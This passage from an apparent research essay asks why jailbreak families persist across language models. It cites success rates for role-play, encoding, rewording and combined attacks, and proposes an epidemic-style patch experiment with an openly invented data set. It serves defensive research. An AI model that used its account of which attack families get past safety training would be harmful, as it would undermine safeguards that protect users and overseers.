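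Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompting methods, including controls, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests. When they replaced the instructions meant to make the model's objectives conflict in two of the jailbreaks, success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% for one and from 25% to zero for the other. This supports competing objectives as a cause, but the evidence is indirect because neither company had disclosed how it trained its model.

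Claude v1.3 is the most relevant case for persistence. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Of four popular role-play prompts, three never worked on it and the fourth worked 9% of the time. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other methods succeeded. This result is consistent with both an underlying weakness that isn't specific to any one family and cross-immunity that is strong within families but weak between them, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

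A jailbreak family can also become more effective without evading any patch. GPT-3.5 almost never answered encoded requests, mainly because it couldn't decode them. GPT-4 could, and the same jailbreak worked on it 34% of the time. Wei and colleagues expected larger models to have more vulnerabilities of this kind. They also argued that scale would not remove competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what developers train models to do.

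Later work on models' internals supports the idea of a conflict. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. They found that some attention heads promote refusal and others promote continuation. On Llama 2 7B, the jailbreak worked 16% of the time on one set of requests. Amplifying three refusal heads cut this to 4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64%. However, they studied only one kind of jailbreak on two small models and cut answers off after 32 tokens, so some answers counted as successes may have complied only at the start.

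Other evidence suggests there is more than one weakness. *HARC* (2026) tracked two internal signals as a model read a prompt, one for recognizing harm and one for refusing. A "Do Anything Now" role-play prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Prompts from PAIR, the automated rewording method, did the reverse, and requests packaged as code suppressed both. A patch that only strengthened the harm signal might therefore do little against role-play.

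Angell and colleagues propose a flaw in how models represent text, which would be another shared weakness. However, a shared weakness doesn't make universal jailbreaks inevitable, since FAR.AI's experts found none for two of the July 2026 flagship models. Those two models may still have the weakness but be protected by better safeguards.

The two causes should also have different effects when techniques are combined. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the strongest combination of simple techniques worked on GPT-4 94% of the time, far more often than its parts did. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model resists one at a time can succeed together, as we would expect from mismatched generalization. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that new jailbreaks were largely combinations of a few skills from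 older ones. Training on varied combinations made models more robust to unseen attacks, with few unnecessary refusals. This is evidence against a weakness that no patch can fix, and it suggests that patching techniques separately may protect against fewer attacks than patching their combinations.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations in three situations. An asterisk marks a prediction that at least one other explanation in the same column shares.

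| Explanation | A developer patches one variant | A company releases a new model | Two models share safety training but not a base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-immunity | Similar variants lose the most success and distant ones the least | Variants unlike those patched before work best | The same variants fail on both* |
| Narrow patches | Only the target and near-copies fail* | Old prompts fail but light rewordings work | The same variants fail on both* |
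| Shared weakness | The rest of the family keeps working* | The family works from the first day* | Different variants work if the weakness is in the base model; the same family works on both if it is in instruction-following |
| Unpatched models | The whole family fails on that model and survives elsewhere | The family works from the first day* until the developer patches it | Both block whatever the shared data cover* |
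| Rediscovery | Newcomers find the family again* | Newcomers find the family again* | Newcomers find the family on each model separately* |

A single patch can't show whether a jailbreak family persists because patches are too narrow or because of a shared weakness, since most of the family would keep working either way. A broader patch, made by training on many varied members of the family, can distinguish the two. It should end the family if earlier patches were merely too narrow, but if the weakness remains, attackers should keep finding new variants however many the developer blocks.

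A jailbreak family could persist because models share a weakness or because developers keep releasing unpatched models. Release-day successes, such as the old prompt that worked word for word on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fit both explanations. Testing whether the family stops working once the developer patches it would help distinguish them.

The last column is also weak because different jailbreak families may need different explanations. In the transfer experiments, safety data had more influence than the base model on one set of jailbreaks, while the base model had more influence on another.

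Rediscovery can explain why a jailbreak family persists only if the models have a weakness for people to rediscover. In a small example from Wei and colleagues, Claude was asked to disguise requests in its own way and produced a well-known encoding. Claude may already have read about jailbreaks that use this encoding, so a clean test needs people who have never seen the old prompts.

The first column is the most useful for the main question, since only cross-immunity predicts that protection declines steadily with distance.

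### A patch experiment with controls

No published study appears to have fitted a multi-strain epidemic model to jailbreak data. The nearest digital precedent is *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations* (Levy, 2019), which fitted an extended version of the basic epidemic model to a year of records from an anti-malware company. From the fitted model, one could identify how a program spread, how fast, and how many machines it would eventually reach. After the company sent out a detection signature, removal was quick if the malware had infected fewer than about 60% of susceptible computers, and took about 3.2 times as long otherwise.

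Levy could observe both infections and the release of signatures, but public jailbreak data rarely include patch dates, so researchers would have to apply the patches themselves. They would fill in the table of variants by models again at regular intervals under the same conditions, making it a panel. On a set date, they would patch a randomly chosen half of the models against one variant. The other half would be controls, showing how much success rates change for other reasons.

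The twin models from Chang and colleagues' experiment would make unusually good controls, because a researcher could patch one twin and leave the other alone. The twins' weights are public, but researchers would need to repeat the study on larger models.

The panel should include variants at several distances from the target, variants from unrelated families, and harmless prompts to detect overcaution. Attackers should also get the same number of attempts to write new variants before and after the patch, and on both patched and control models. Some attackers should not see the old prompts, so that the study can measure rediscovery. Clymer and colleagues note that patches would rarely come into play during an ordinary safety test, so they propose deliberately creating extra cases, and this study would have to do the same.

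The success rate of variant v on model m at date t can then be written as

a(v, m, t) = a(v, m, 0) × u(t) × Π (1 − K(v, b)),

where the product runs over every patch b that model m has received by that date. The factor u(t) is the change common to all models, which the controls reveal. The K values form a grid with variants down the side and patches along the top. A patch's effect on its own target lies on the diagonal, and cross-immunity lies off it.

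Researchers would fit two versions of this equation to the early dates. In the full version, K declines with the distance between v and b. In the restricted version, every off-diagonal K is zero, so a patch affects only its target. They would then test which version better predicts the later dates, which they left out of the fitting. Comparing the fits on the early dates isn't enough, because the full version has more numbers to adjust and will nearly always fit those dates better.

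*An Analytically Tractable Framework for Multi-Strain Epidemics* (2026) describes the same restriction for two strains. A past infection multiplies a host's susceptibility to the other strain by a factor σ, which corresponds to 1 − K. A σ of 1 means no cross-immunity, and a σ above 1 means the first infection makes the second more likely. The full version should also allow values above 1, since some patches have made other jailbreaks more effective.

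### Why the null model must not build in coexistence

The restricted version is a flawed baseline. Suppose a researcher accidentally enters one template twice, as X and Y, and a developer patches X. Both entries stop working, but the restricted version predicts that Y still works and so the family survives, even though the family contains only one template.

Lipsitch, Colijn and colleagues identified this problem in disease models in *No coexistence for free*. They argue that a model should behave neutrally when its strains are indistinguishable. Colijn, Cohen and colleagues (2009) explain in *What is the mechanism for persistent coexistence of drug-susceptible and drug-resistant strains* that, for a model to be neutral, relabeling identical strains must not change the course of the epidemic, and the model must not push the strains toward any particular mix.

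Gog and Grenfell's equations fail this test if the cross-immunity terms are zero. If we take one strain with R0 = 2 and label a tenth of its infections A and the rest B, the equations treat A and B as unrelated diseases, even though only the labels have changed. Each rises to the level that the original strain had alone, so total infections double and the mix moves from 10:90 to 50:50.

Colijn and colleagues asked why drug-resistant and drug-sensitive pneumococcus bacteria coexist, when simple competition models predict that one type should replace the other. In Spain, for example, the share of non-invasive samples with reduced sensitivity to penicillin stayed around 60% from the late 1980s to 1996. The researchers built five neutral models with features such as antibiotic treatment and day-care centers, and coexistence was possible in all of them but usually rare. Two changes made it typical,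 and one was to let each strain compete more strongly with itself than with the other. The restricted version does the same thing in an extreme form. A researcher who began with that assumption would have found coexistence whatever its real cause.

Le and colleagues avoid the problem in their coinfection model by letting a host catch a second copy of the strain it already carries. When all strains are identical, the label of a second infection then doesn't affect how likely it is.

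For jailbreaks, the restricted version is still useful for stating the narrow-patches explanation. The neutral comparison is a third version, in which a patch gives the same protection against every variant, including its target. The full version also passes the duplicate test, provided protection at zero distance equals the patch's direct effect.

Malaria research provides a precedent. In *Networks of genetic similarity reveal non-neutral processes shape strain structure*, He, Pilosof and colleagues (2018) simulated parasites in hosts that gained immunity to the specific variants they had caught, general protection after any infection, or no immunity. The researchers matched the length of infections across the three simulations so that it could not explain differences in strain patterns.

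They then compared the simulations with parasites from 161 infections in Ghana. For the most similar 10% of parasite pairs, the data matched the simulations of specific immunity almost perfectly. The result held for the top 25%, but when He and colleagues included less similar pairs, the data matched the simulations of general protection instead. They argue that the less similar pairs are uninformative because they share at most one gene. Researchers studying jailbreaks could face the same choice and should decide which variants count as similar before seeing the results.

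### An invented data set

Suppose a jailbreak family has four role-play variants, R1 to R4, each one step further from R1 than the last. Researchers test these and an unrelated encoding variant, E, on two groups of models. Attack success rates start out identical in both groups. The researchers then patch the first group against R1 and leave the second as controls.

| Variant | Both groups before | Patched group after | Control group after | K |
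|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (target) | 60% | 3% | 54% | 0.94 |
| R2 | 50% | 9% | 45% | 0.80 |
| R3 | 40% | 18% | 36% | 0.50 |
| R4 | 50% | 36% | 45% | 0.20 |
| E | 40% | 32% | 36% | 0.11 |

Because success fell by a tenth on the control models, K compares the two groups after the patch. Protection declines with each step, nearly to the level for the unrelated variant. The average K is 0.51, the value for the version with equal protection.

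Later, the researchers patch the second group against R4 and use the first group as the control. The first group's rates don't change this time. R3 is now the target's closest relative, and R1 is its most distant. The next table shows what each version predicts from the first patch alone.

| Variant | K declines with distance | Only the target is affected | Equal protection | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
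| R3 | 7% | 36% | 18% | 10% |
| R2 | 23% | 45% | 22% | 20% |
| R1 | 43% | 54% | 26% | 45% |
| E | 32% | 36% | 18% | 33% |
| Average error | 2 points | 16 points | 11 points | |

The version with declining protection clearly fits best. It fits better than the target-only version, which shows that protection spreads beyond the target, and better than the equal-protection version, which shows that protection depends on similarity. But with only four variants, the predicted order would occur one time in 24 even if distance made no difference, so a real study would need many more variants and patches.

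Cross-immunity therefore exists in this data set, but that doesn't establish that it explains persistence. A variant counts as working here if it succeeds at least 30% of the time. After the first patch, R4 is the only role-play variant that still works on the patched models. With a target-only patch, R2 and R3 would also work, while complete cross-immunity would have eliminated the family from those models. The family therefore persists on the patched models because protection doesn't extend to R4.

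Suppose researchers log 1,000 successful role-play jailbreaks across the industry in the following month. Old prompts on unpatched models account for 850 of them, and R4 on patched models accounts for the other 150. Making the protection on patched models complete would therefore remove at most 150 successes. In this case, cross-immunity explains which variant survived on patched models, but most of the family's persistence is due to unpatched models.

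The testers without access to old prompts could still change part of this verdict. If they found R4 or something like it on the patched models within their budget, the family would have returned there even if nobody had saved the original. Rediscovery would then explain where the variant came from, but the variant would still have worked only because cross-immunity was incomplete.

### Where the data can mislead

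A jailbreak's popularity is a poor measure of its success. Wei and colleagues tested four role-play prompts, all top-ranked on JailbreakChat in April 2023 by votes or by the site's own score. The prompts' success rates on GPT-4 ranged from zero to 75%.

Piet and colleagues developed a monitoring method that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request inside it, tries the jailbreak with other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers. Applied to dated logs, the method could measure whether a jailbreak worked instead of how often people shared it. It missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks when set to flag 1% of ordinary queries. The test would have to use the model version deployed when the prompts were logged, which outsiders often can't get.

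Researchers can save every answer and rescore the whole panel with the new judge, so that a change of judge is not mistaken for a patch.

Selecting variants by their early results causes a subtler error. Imagine 100 variants that each truly work half the time. In 20 attempts each, about 25 of them will score 60% or more by luck, and those 25 will average 64%. If a researcher retests only those 25, their average will fall back to 50%, giving an apparent K of 0.22 without any patch. Chang and colleagues avoided this by choosing the most effective prompts from half of a model's answers and measuring success on the other half. Before each experiment, they also fixed their predictions and how they would interpret the results.

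The definition of a family can also determine the answer in advance. If researchers group together the variants that one patch stopped, cross-immunity within families will be high by construction. If they extend a family to include whatever still works, it can never die out. In *Competition for hosts modulates vast antigenic diversity to generate persistent strain structure*, Pilosof, He and colleagues (2019) grouped malaria parasites by their genetic similarity over time. Researchers might similarly group jailbreaks by the skills that Dabas and colleagues extracted from older ones, as long as they assign those skills from the text of each prompt before anyone applies a patch.
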